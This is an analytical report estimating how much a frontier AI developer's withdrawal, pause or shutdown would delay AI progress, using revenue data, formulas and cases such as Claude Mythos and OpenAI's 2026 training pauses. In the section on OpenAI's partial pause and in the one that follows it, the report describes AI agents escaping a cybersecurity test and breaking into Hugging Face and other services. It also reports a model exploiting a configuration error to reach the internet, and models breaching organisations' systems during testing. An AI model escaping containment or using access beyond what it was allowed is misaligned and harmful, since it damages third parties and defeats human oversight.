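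*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue reached $17 billion. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) relays figures for OpenAI from the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | $68 billion (third quarter of 2026, times four) | $50 billion (end of November 2026) |
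| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Latest fundraising | $81 billion from going public in November | Struggling to complete a $20 billion round |

Customers can switch developers quickly. Several business leaders told Axios that their IT teams avoid long commitments to any one model to keep that option. In March 2026, according to figures that Jordamøn attributes to Axios, Anthropic received 73% of spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time, and OpenAI about 27%. In late 2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 40% of the business market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI disputes that estimate and points out that Menlo has invested in Anthropic.

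OpenAI's recent trouble also suggests that customers are sensitive to how good the newest model is. Its revenue stopped growing after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). At the end of November, revenue was 20% below what the company had hoped for.

Suppose Anthropic shut down and half of its revenue, or $8.5 billion a quarter, went to OpenAI. If serving the new customers used up half of this, OpenAI would have $4.25 billion left. Its total costs in the third quarter were at most about $26 billion, so it could spend roughly 16% more on everything, including chips for research. By Greenblatt's formula, 16% more research compute raises the pace by 7%. With a two-month lag and a target 24 months away, the delay would shrink from two months to 0.3.

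Adding the gain from inherited revenue to the gain from taking over Anthropic's chips would count some of the benefit twice, since OpenAI would spend much of the money on computing power. Money is also less useful when there are few chips to buy. Anthropic has $895.4 billion of compute commitments, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and rivals could use the inherited revenue much sooner if that capacity became available to them.

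Investors are harder to predict. Some of Anthropic's investors might put money into OpenAI or Google instead, which would help OpenAI in particular. But if the largest AI company gave up most of its future revenue because it thought its next model was too dangerous, other investors might decide that the whole industry was a worse investment. A shutdown caused by bad management would probably frighten them less.

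An exit would also change how long a good model stays profitable. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers recover a large part of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and push margins down. Ball was complaining about government restrictions that delayed releases, but his point also applies to withdrawals. In mid-October 2026, Google was about two and a half months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Without Anthropic, OpenAI could have charged high prices for most of that time.

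The extra profit would let OpenAI train its next model sooner, but it would also make that model less urgent, because the current one would keep earning money for longer. Which effect is larger depends on whether money or motivation limits the company. OpenAI currently loses more than it earns and has trouble raising money, so inherited revenue would probably affect its pace more than weaker competition would. Google has plenty of money from its other businesses, so it would gain less.

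### Telling the two effects apart

After a withdrawal, outsiders could compare what the remaining developers did with the plans they had announced beforehand.

| What to check | If lost urgency dominates (s is positive) | If inherited resources dominate (s is negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' research spending | Below earlier plans | Above earlier plans |
| Time between rivals' best models | Longer | Shorter |
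| Total investment in AI developers | Falls | Roughly unchanged, with more going to rivals |
| Use of new revenue | Profits, cheaper models, side projects | Larger training runs and more experiments |

OpenAI led alone for a year after GPT-4, and in that time it made its models cheaper and faster but hardly any smarter. This seems to fit the middle column, but it isn't clear evidence of lost urgency, because OpenAI may simply have needed that long to build something better.

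Rivals could also spend more while hurrying less, and then only the pace of frontier progress would show which effect was stronger. A one-point ECI difference between models could easily be noise, so a 10% change in pace, which amounts to 1.4 points a year at the recent trend, would probably take two years or more to detect. Spending would probably give an earlier clue. Google's parent company reports its capital spending every quarter, but OpenAI is still private, so outsiders would have to rely on press reports for its figures.

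If Anthropic withdrew now, the resources its rivals inherited would probably affect their pace more in the first year than any loss of urgency. Customers can switch within weeks, and OpenAI and Google would still be close enough to worry each other. Lost urgency would matter more later, especially if one of them pulled well ahead of the other. Even a small slowdown adds months to the delay in reaching distant targets.

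## Cases of developers that paused, held back or fell behind

No leading developer has chosen to leave the frontier for good, so nobody has seen how rivals would respond. The closest cases are all recent. In 2026, Anthropic kept a model off the market for two months and OpenAI halted some of its training. Meta and xAI fell behind unintentionally.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic considered the model too good at hacking for general sale. Nine weeks later, on June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

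Anthropic kept training in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5, which also came out that week, scored 36.7% on a test of complete cyberattacks, up from 29.2% for Mythos Preview. Because the frontier includes unreleased models, holding Mythos Preview back did not delay the frontier. But the case shows how soon a rival could match a model whose outputs it could not copy.

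At first, OpenAI seemed to be about three weeks behind Mythos. On April 30, the UK's AI Security Institute published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 runs. Mythos had completed it in 3 of 10, and no model before Mythos had completed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On the institute's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos, 71.4% to 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

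However, the AI Security Institute had tested an early version of Mythos. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the same attack in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer version of Mythos also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no previous model had completed. Ten runs is a small sample, but Epoch AI found a similar gap when it combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks.

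Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was itself about three months ahead of the trend, so Mythos Preview led it by about four months of normal progress. At that pace, OpenAI would have caught up around the end of August. On September 3 it released GPT-6 Astra, which, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index. OpenAI already had some version of Astra in early August, so it may have matched Mythos a little sooner.

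Mythos's lead was less clear in finding flaws than in exploiting them. The companies with early access reported far more flaws than usual, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free usage, and Epoch AI thinks some of the increase came from the extra searching. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Mythos's lead in general capability was also small. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* relays an estimate by the writer Ramez Naam that Mythos moved Claude from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them, though Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the analysis meant much. An Anthropic withdrawal in April 2026 might have delayed the frontier by four or five months in writing exploits and by much less overall.

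### OpenAI's partial pause

In mid-July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They also got into four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Separately, on August 7, OpenAI decided that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the level of hacking ability that its safety rules call "critical".

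OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post from August 18, explains what the company had stopped.

| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Stopped them right after the break-in, then restarted them case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Stopped it for two weeks |
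| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Put it on hold, with no restart date |
| Astra training and tests that fell short of new security rules | Kept many of them paused until they met the rules |
| Smaller training runs, other research and products | Continued |

Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns. Most of the pause concerned later models, so OpenAI could still release Astra, which it called a "generational leap", 16 days after the post. Altman wrote on August 18 that OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause affected releases further out. Astra had come from OpenAI's largest training run up to then, which used more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The run on hold was presumably for a successor. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*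 reported in late August that this run still hadn't started.

OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests. Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much time it lost. 杨 reported in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that executives gave no estimate of how long the new safety procedures would delay the company's work.

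In September, OpenAI paused again, this time by stopping training of its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training had resumed by October 24, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the pause lasted less than eight weeks.

No rival is known to have stopped in response to either pause. Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's release. Anthropic had a similar reason to stop. B360 Nepal's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after its tools launched cyberattack* reports that Anthropic disclosed in late July that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during testing. But Anthropic announced no delay to its training until November 30.

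The frontier didn't visibly slow either. The highest ECI score rose from 162.5 in mid-August to 174 on November 9, a gain of about 11 points when the trend would have added three or four. By September 8, an unreleased OpenAI model stronger than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. But developers had probably done much of the work on that autumn's models before July, so any delay from the pauses may not show up until 2027. Even then it should be small, because the pauses were short and partial.

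The new safeguards could delay OpenAI more than the August pause did. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If this applied to all its research computing, the same chips would do 83% as much work. By Greenblatt's formula, OpenAI's pace would then fall by about 8%, a delay of roughly a month per year. The true figure is probably much lower, since OpenAI doesn't monitor everything and its monitoring should come to use less computing.

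### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI fell behind while trying to keep up. Meta had been much closer to the frontier in 2024, and xAI had led some benchmarks in July 2025, but by August 2026 both were five to six months behind. Both lost senior researchers during that period.

Specialised tests suggest that Meta was far behind in hacking. In Epoch AI's data, its Muse Spark model scored 0% on a test of complete cyberattacks, while Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 0%, so the test doesn't distinguish Meta from a company much closer to the frontier.

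The frontier kept rising at about 14 ECI points a year during this period. A follower's decline should have little effect on when the frontier reaches a given level, because the follower was unlikely to get there first. The steady trend therefore doesn't show that any large AI developer could drop out without a noticeable effect.

The earlier probability model can be applied to two leading companies with the same expected arrival date and a third expected to arrive six months later, each with a standard deviation of four months. Removing the third company delays the first arrival by an average of about four days, while removing one of the leaders delays it by about two months. A four-day delay would be too small to find in any benchmark data.

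Meta and xAI also remained in business. Meta kept spending heavily on AI, and after merging with xAI, SpaceX rented out so much computing power that xAI's troubles may have helped Anthropic. The leading developers weren't relying on either company to show them what was possible. OpenAI's year without much improvement after GPT-4 is better evidence of what happens when a leader makes little progress.

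### Promises to stop if others do

A leader's exit could cause a much longer delay if other companies followed. Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all indicated that they would stop if others did.

The employees' letter of July 2026 likewise acknowledged that no company could risk slowing down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Besides Amodei, its signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune. Axios reported that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and that Altman had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development.

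The executives describe what economists call an assurance game, in which each player prefers to stop as long as everyone else does. Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. If that were right, the executives' promises would be worthless, because a company would want to continue even if its rivals had stopped. One company's exit is not enough to stop the others in either game. If Anthropic left, OpenAI and Google would have one fewer company to wait for, but they would still be waiting for each other, and both could point to xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers.

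Calls for restraint grew in September. Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving because he thought both his company and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quoted a sceptical New York legislator, Alex Bores, who said technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for compulsory outside audits.

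The agreement the companies then signed supports Bores's suspicion to some extent. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

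In Gan's model, such an agreement doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before by going faster. A common limit on research would stretch the race from 18 months to 69. The accord's audits could still make AI safer, but even requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would only cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while the common limit would cut it to 4%. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions about the danger. The accord itself doesn't address speed, which suggests that the companies were more willing to accept inspections than to slow down.

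### Whether a public stop would change minds

Supporters of a unilateral stop rely on the promises, but they also argue that the public and politicians would have to take the danger seriously if a company worth over a trillion dollars gave up its business because of it. Under a milder proposal, Anthropic would pause for three months, move everyone to safety research, let outsiders verify that it had stopped, and challenge its rivals to do the same. Companies that are behind, such as Meta and xAI, would be unlikely to overtake it in that time.

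The response to Mythos gives this argument some support. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model, and Axios reported that the company's disclosures in April jolted the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. The head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute. But governments may have been reacting to what Mythos could do, and might have been just as alarmed if Anthropic had sold it.

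Concrete evidence of danger seems to have had more effect than appeals. In June, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development worldwide, but the response was weaker than the company had hoped, according to an analysis from Fudan University. The employees' letter attracted more than 1,000 signatures in July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. A company that wanted its exit to persuade others would therefore probably need to publish its evidence of danger in enough detail for rivals to check their own models. OpenAI's board gave only a vague reason when it dismissed Altman in 2023, and most of the staff sided with him.

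Critics reply that a company can leave only once, and that its rivals could wait for the attention to pass. People who already distrust the industry might also think the company was losing money and wanted an excuse to quit. This objection is weaker for Anthropic than for most companies, since it was close to breaking even in the third quarter of 2026.

The US government's position makes it easier for rivals not to join a pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." An administration that holds this view might treat one company's exit as a reason to help the others go faster.

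The critics' reply is convincing about a permanent shutdown but less so about a timed pause, which a company can repeat. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice within about three months and was still near the front in November. But a pause that sets a company back so little is also a weaker signal to rivals. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Altman reassured customers that new models were coming, which gave rivals little reason to think they could safely slow down too.

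A stop might be worth trying even if other developers probably wouldn't follow. If there were a 10% chance that one leader's exit would persuade the other two to halt for a year, that would add as much as 1.2 months to the expected delay, more than half the usual two-month gap between the leading companies. It would add less if a Chinese developer reached the frontier during that year. Nobody has good evidence for the 10% figure, and the response to OpenAI's pauses suggests the chance would be lower for a stop like those.

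Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run is a somewhat better test of whether other developers follow a pause, because it came with a public appeal for the whole industry to slow down. If they do follow, OpenAI or Google would probably delay a large training run without first having an accident.

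## Published estimates and a worked calculation

Few people have estimated how long AI would be delayed if leading developers withdrew. Most of the published figures come from online discussions about AI safety and are personal judgements rather than estimates derived from data. Gan's model gives the delay if one of three equal companies withdrew, but no forecasting group or AI company seems to have published an estimate for a particular company leaving today.

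### The published figures

| Scenario | Estimated delay | Date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic disappear | One to two years | About 2023 | Language models already looked promising enough for others to take over |
| The same three shut down | Possibly a few decades | About 2023 | No other company had a serious plan for human-level AI |
| The same three stop | Five to ten years | 2025 | Everyone else was following them or not seriously trying |
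| OpenAI never pursues large language models | Years to decades | About 2023 | Research can stall when an idea is unfashionable |
| Nobody campaigns early about human-level AI | Six months to a year, as of 2025 | 2025 | The idea was already widespread |
| Anthropic never exists | Three to five months | 2023 | OpenAI would have released products later |
| One of three equal companies almost stops | About two months | 2026 | Gan's model of racing companies |

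The estimates for losing all three leaders differ so much because people disagree about who else is seriously trying to build human-level AI. The person who guessed five to ten years thought that most language-model start-ups were only pretending to work on it, that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers mostly followed the leaders, and that Meta was pursuing dead ends. Their main example was o1, because other developers invested heavily in reasoning models only after its release. The person who guessed one to two years thought language models had already shown enough promise that other companies would continue the work.

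The working formula can be turned round to show what each guess implies. If D is the delay, the fall in the remaining developers' pace is

s = (D − L)/(D + H)

Suppose the best of the remaining developers is six months behind and the leaders would have reached the target in 24 months.

| Estimated delay | Implied fall in pace |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 17% |
| 2 years | 38% |
| 5 years | 64% |
| 10 years | 79% |

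These percentages depend on how far away the target is. The guesses were about human-level AI, which the people who made them may have expected much later. If human-level AI was ten years away, a five-year delay would require a fall of only 30%.

Followers' progress could slow by 64% to 79% if they get most of it from copying. At constant speeds, the follower in Gan's model of copying would reach the 24-month target about nine years late, compared with six months late for a follower that kept its old pace without copying.

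A delay of five to ten years now looks too long for a target two years away. Moonshot, xAI and Meta have all built models within about six months of the frontier, and they could hire many of the leaders' researchers and rent their chips. They already know that reasoning models work. But no Chinese model has set an ECI record, and xAI rents out chips, which raises doubts about how hard it is trying. One commenter on *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argued that xAI wouldn't sell so much computing power to Anthropic if it were close to the frontier. One to two years seems more likely, though it is still a guess.

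Some people count even fewer serious competitors. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies defining the course of AI. It reports that several Google DeepMind engineers threatened to leave if they had to use Google's tools instead of Claude, but acknowledges that Google has enormous profits and almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined. By October 2026, Google was less than three months behind the leaders, so leaving it out of the count would overstate the delay.

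### A history without the early advocates

The estimate of six months to a year is for a different scenario, a world without Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom or anyone like them. Yudkowsky and Bostrom popularised the idea that superintelligent AI could be dangerous, and Yudkowsky also helped connect the founders of AI companies with funders. The person who made the estimate thought this had sped up AI development only slightly, because science fiction, the Turing test and the chess computer Deep Blue had already interested plenty of technical people in thinking machines.

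*the counterfactual quiet agi timeline* describes a scenario with a longer delay, in which people learn about language models in a "productivity spring" of 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's actual release. People who find this plausible doubt that Microsoft and Facebook would have chosen to focus on language models. They also note that the world neglected solar power for a couple of decades despite knowing how to produce it.

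Neither figure is much help in estimating the effect of a withdrawal today, because removing the people who inspired an industry is different from removing one company after the industry has hundreds of billions of dollars and a proven method. An early delay could also shrink later. Chips would have kept improving while nobody scaled up language models, so progress could have been unusually fast once somebody did.

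### Estimates for one company

Estimates of the delay from a single company's withdrawal are mostly qualitative. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky said that if Anthropic dropped out, progress would slow, mostly because some people would no longer be working on more capable AI. If everybody who shared his worries stayed away from such work, he expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down". He thought the effect would have been bigger ten years earlier, but still moderate.

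If "slight" means a 5% fall in pace, a target 24 months away would arrive 1.3 months late, and a 10% fall would make it 2.7 months late. Karnofsky's reasoning also depends on researchers leaving the field. If Anthropic's staff all joined rivals, the loss of talent he describes would mostly disappear. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a strong personal interest in the conclusion, as he acknowledges.

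*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* is more critical of Anthropic but reaches a similar conclusion, that Anthropic shortens timelines "at least a little", though not by much. It argues that Anthropic makes OpenAI hurry because OpenAI has only two or three real competitors, and suggests that Anthropic's founding and Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI probably brought advanced AI forward significantly. If so, the 2023 estimate of three to five months, which covered only about the previous nine months, can't simply be reversed to predict what Anthropic's exit would do now, because rivals would keep what they had already learned and built in response to Anthropic.

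### Four scenarios for a target 24 months away

The calculation below applies the working formula to the four kinds of withdrawal. L is the runner-up's lag in months and s is the fall in the remaining developers' pace.

| Kind of withdrawal | Assumption about rivals | L | s | When the target arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown with release | They absorb the leader's staff, chips and customers and speed up | 1 | −0.05 | 6 days early |
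| Timed pause of at least a month | They keep their old pace | 1 | 0 | 1 month late |
| Research stop | They lose some ideas and urgency | 2 | 0.1 | 4.9 months late |
| Shutdown with idle chips | They lose a pacesetter and gain little | 3 | 0.25 | 12 months late |

The lags come from the measured gaps between the leading companies. The runner-up has averaged about two months behind since 2025, so two months is the central value. One month fits a company that is barely ahead and may lose its lead, and it is close to the 1.1 months the probability model gave for removing one of three equal companies. Three months fits a clear leader, since the same model gave 3.1 months for removing a company expected to arrive four months before its rivals.

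The estimate of the pace change is harder to justify because nobody has measured it. One way to estimate it is to multiply the separate effects from the sections on compute, researchers, economic models and simultaneous invention.

| Effect on rivals over the 24 months | Pace multiplied by |
|---|---|
| They get a third of the leader's chips | 1.08 |
| They hire half its researchers, who need six months to settle in | 1.10 |
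| They face weaker competition, as in Gan's model | 0.90 |
| They lose the leader's ideas, but would have found three-quarters of them anyway | 0.96 |
| All four together | 1.03 |

With these middling values, the gains and losses nearly cancel, so a pace change close to zero is reasonable even if several of the individual effects are large. The result doesn't show that rivals would speed up, because each number is uncertain by more than the final 3% and the effects may not be independent.

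In the shutdown with release, rivals could gain much more than 5%. If two equal rivals took over all the leader's chips and researchers at once and used them as effectively as their own, Greenblatt's formula would raise their pace by 50%. The scenario assumes rivals lose most of this gain because contracts delay the transfer, customers use many of the chips, new staff need time to settle in and competition weakens. A gain of 15% would bring the target forward by 2.3 months.

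During a timed pause, rivals don't gain the leader's staff or chips, and they know the leader may soon return. It is therefore reasonable to assume that their pace doesn't change. As with Anthropic's six-week postponement, the delay can't be longer than the pause unless rivals slow down too.

If the leader stopped research, its chips would mostly keep serving its customers. If a quarter of its researchers joined rivals after six months, the rivals' pace would rise by about 5%. Weaker competition and the loss of some ideas would more than offset that rise, giving a net fall of about 9%, close to the 10% in the scenario.

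The 25% fall in rivals' pace in the last scenario needs stronger assumptions, because leaving the leader's chips idle would only keep rivals from speeding up. For their pace to fall by about 24%, rivals would have to respond to weaker competition as in Gan's model and also lose the 15% of their pace that came from the leader's ideas. This assumes they find none of those ideas themselves and gain nothing from the leader's researchers. If half the researchers joined them, the delay would be about eight months instead of 12.

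### Which input matters most

The same four scenarios give very different delays for nearer and more distant targets. The columns show how long the leader would have needed to reach the target, and the delays are in months.

| Kind of withdrawal | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown with release | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.9 |
| Timed pause | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
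| Research stop | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| Shutdown with idle chips | 6.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |

With the research stop as the baseline and a target 24 months away, raising the lag alone from one month to three increases the delay from 3.8 to 6.0 months. Changing the pace alone from a 5% rise to a 25% fall increases it from 0.8 to 10.7 months. Uncertainty about the pace therefore affects the delay more than four times as much as uncertainty about the lag. Across these ranges, the pace has the larger effect for any target more than about four months away.

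The lag is the only input with good data. Better benchmarks could show whether OpenAI is one month behind Anthropic or three, but most of the uncertainty about a two-year target would remain.

The delay also depends on how long the change in pace lasts. If the remaining developers were 25% slower for a year and then recovered, the delay in the last scenario would be six months and would not grow for more distant targets. The 24-month delay for a target five years away would therefore fall to six months. The large figures in the last column hold only if no other company takes over as pacesetter within five years, which is hard to believe while two strong companies remain.

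### Why the delays don't add up

Published guesses of the delay from losing all three leaders are in years, while the likely delay from losing one is usually in months. Both can be right. Suppose companies A, B and C would reach a certain capability level in 24, 25 and 26 months, and D, the next fastest, would reach it in 36. Assume that no company's pace changes when another leaves.

| Companies that withdraw | First to reach the level | Arrival | Delay |
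|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | Month 24 | None |
| A only | B | Month 25 | 1 month |
| B only | A | Month 24 | None |
| C only | A | Month 24 | None |
| A and B | C | Month 26 | 2 months |
| A, B and C | D | Month 36 | 12 months |

The delays from removing each company alone add up to one month, but removing all three causes a delay of 12 months. Each company is a backup for the others, so its absence hardly matters while they remain. If A, B and C leave in that order, their departures add one month, one month and ten months respectively. C appears responsible for most of the delay only because it leaves last.

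The *Shapley value* is one way to divide the credit. It averages each company's contribution over all six possible orders of departure. A gets 4.8 months, B 3.8 and C 3.3, which add up to 12 before rounding. The Shapley value measures a company's share of what the group does together, so it doesn't predict what would happen if only that company left.

Changes in pace would probably make the difference even larger, because if all three companies left, the remaining developers would have nobody ahead of them to copy. They might take over a lot of chips and staff, but they would have to decide for themselves which expensive ideas to try.

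### When every company calls its share negligible

In the example, B and C can each truthfully say that stopping alone would cause no delay, and A can say that it would cause a delay of only one month. The three companies together could still make a large difference. A company that calls its share negligible is assuming that everyone else continues, which is the right assumption for a decision that won't affect the others.

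Karnofsky defended this reasoning in 2023. He accepted that a world in which many people join AI companies seems worse than one in which almost nobody does, but he thought the second world wasn't achievable, because most people advancing AI didn't believe in or care about existential risk and wouldn't stop just because somebody more worried did. In the 2025 interview he said his decision to leave the race had little or no correlation with other people's decisions, so he rejected the idea that the race was mainly a coordination problem.

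This argument was stronger before the public appeals of 2026. Karnofsky said he would be very surprised if Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or China's AI developers secretly wanted to slow down. Their views matter less if, as in the example, the three leading companies are a year ahead of everyone else. The leaders of those three companies have since said they would stop if the others did. Staff at more than one company have made the same point. Axios quoted Leo Gao of OpenAI as saying, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

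Many people can want coordination while none is willing to go first. An article in Lawfare suggests that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should continue, though they can't all be right. The article also mentions the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked every developer to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused.

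A company deciding whether to leave first should therefore estimate both the delay from leaving alone and the chance that others would follow. In the example, A's exit causes one month of delay if B and C continue and 12 months if they both leave too. If A's exit had a 9% chance of persuading both and otherwise persuaded neither, the expected delay would double to about two months.
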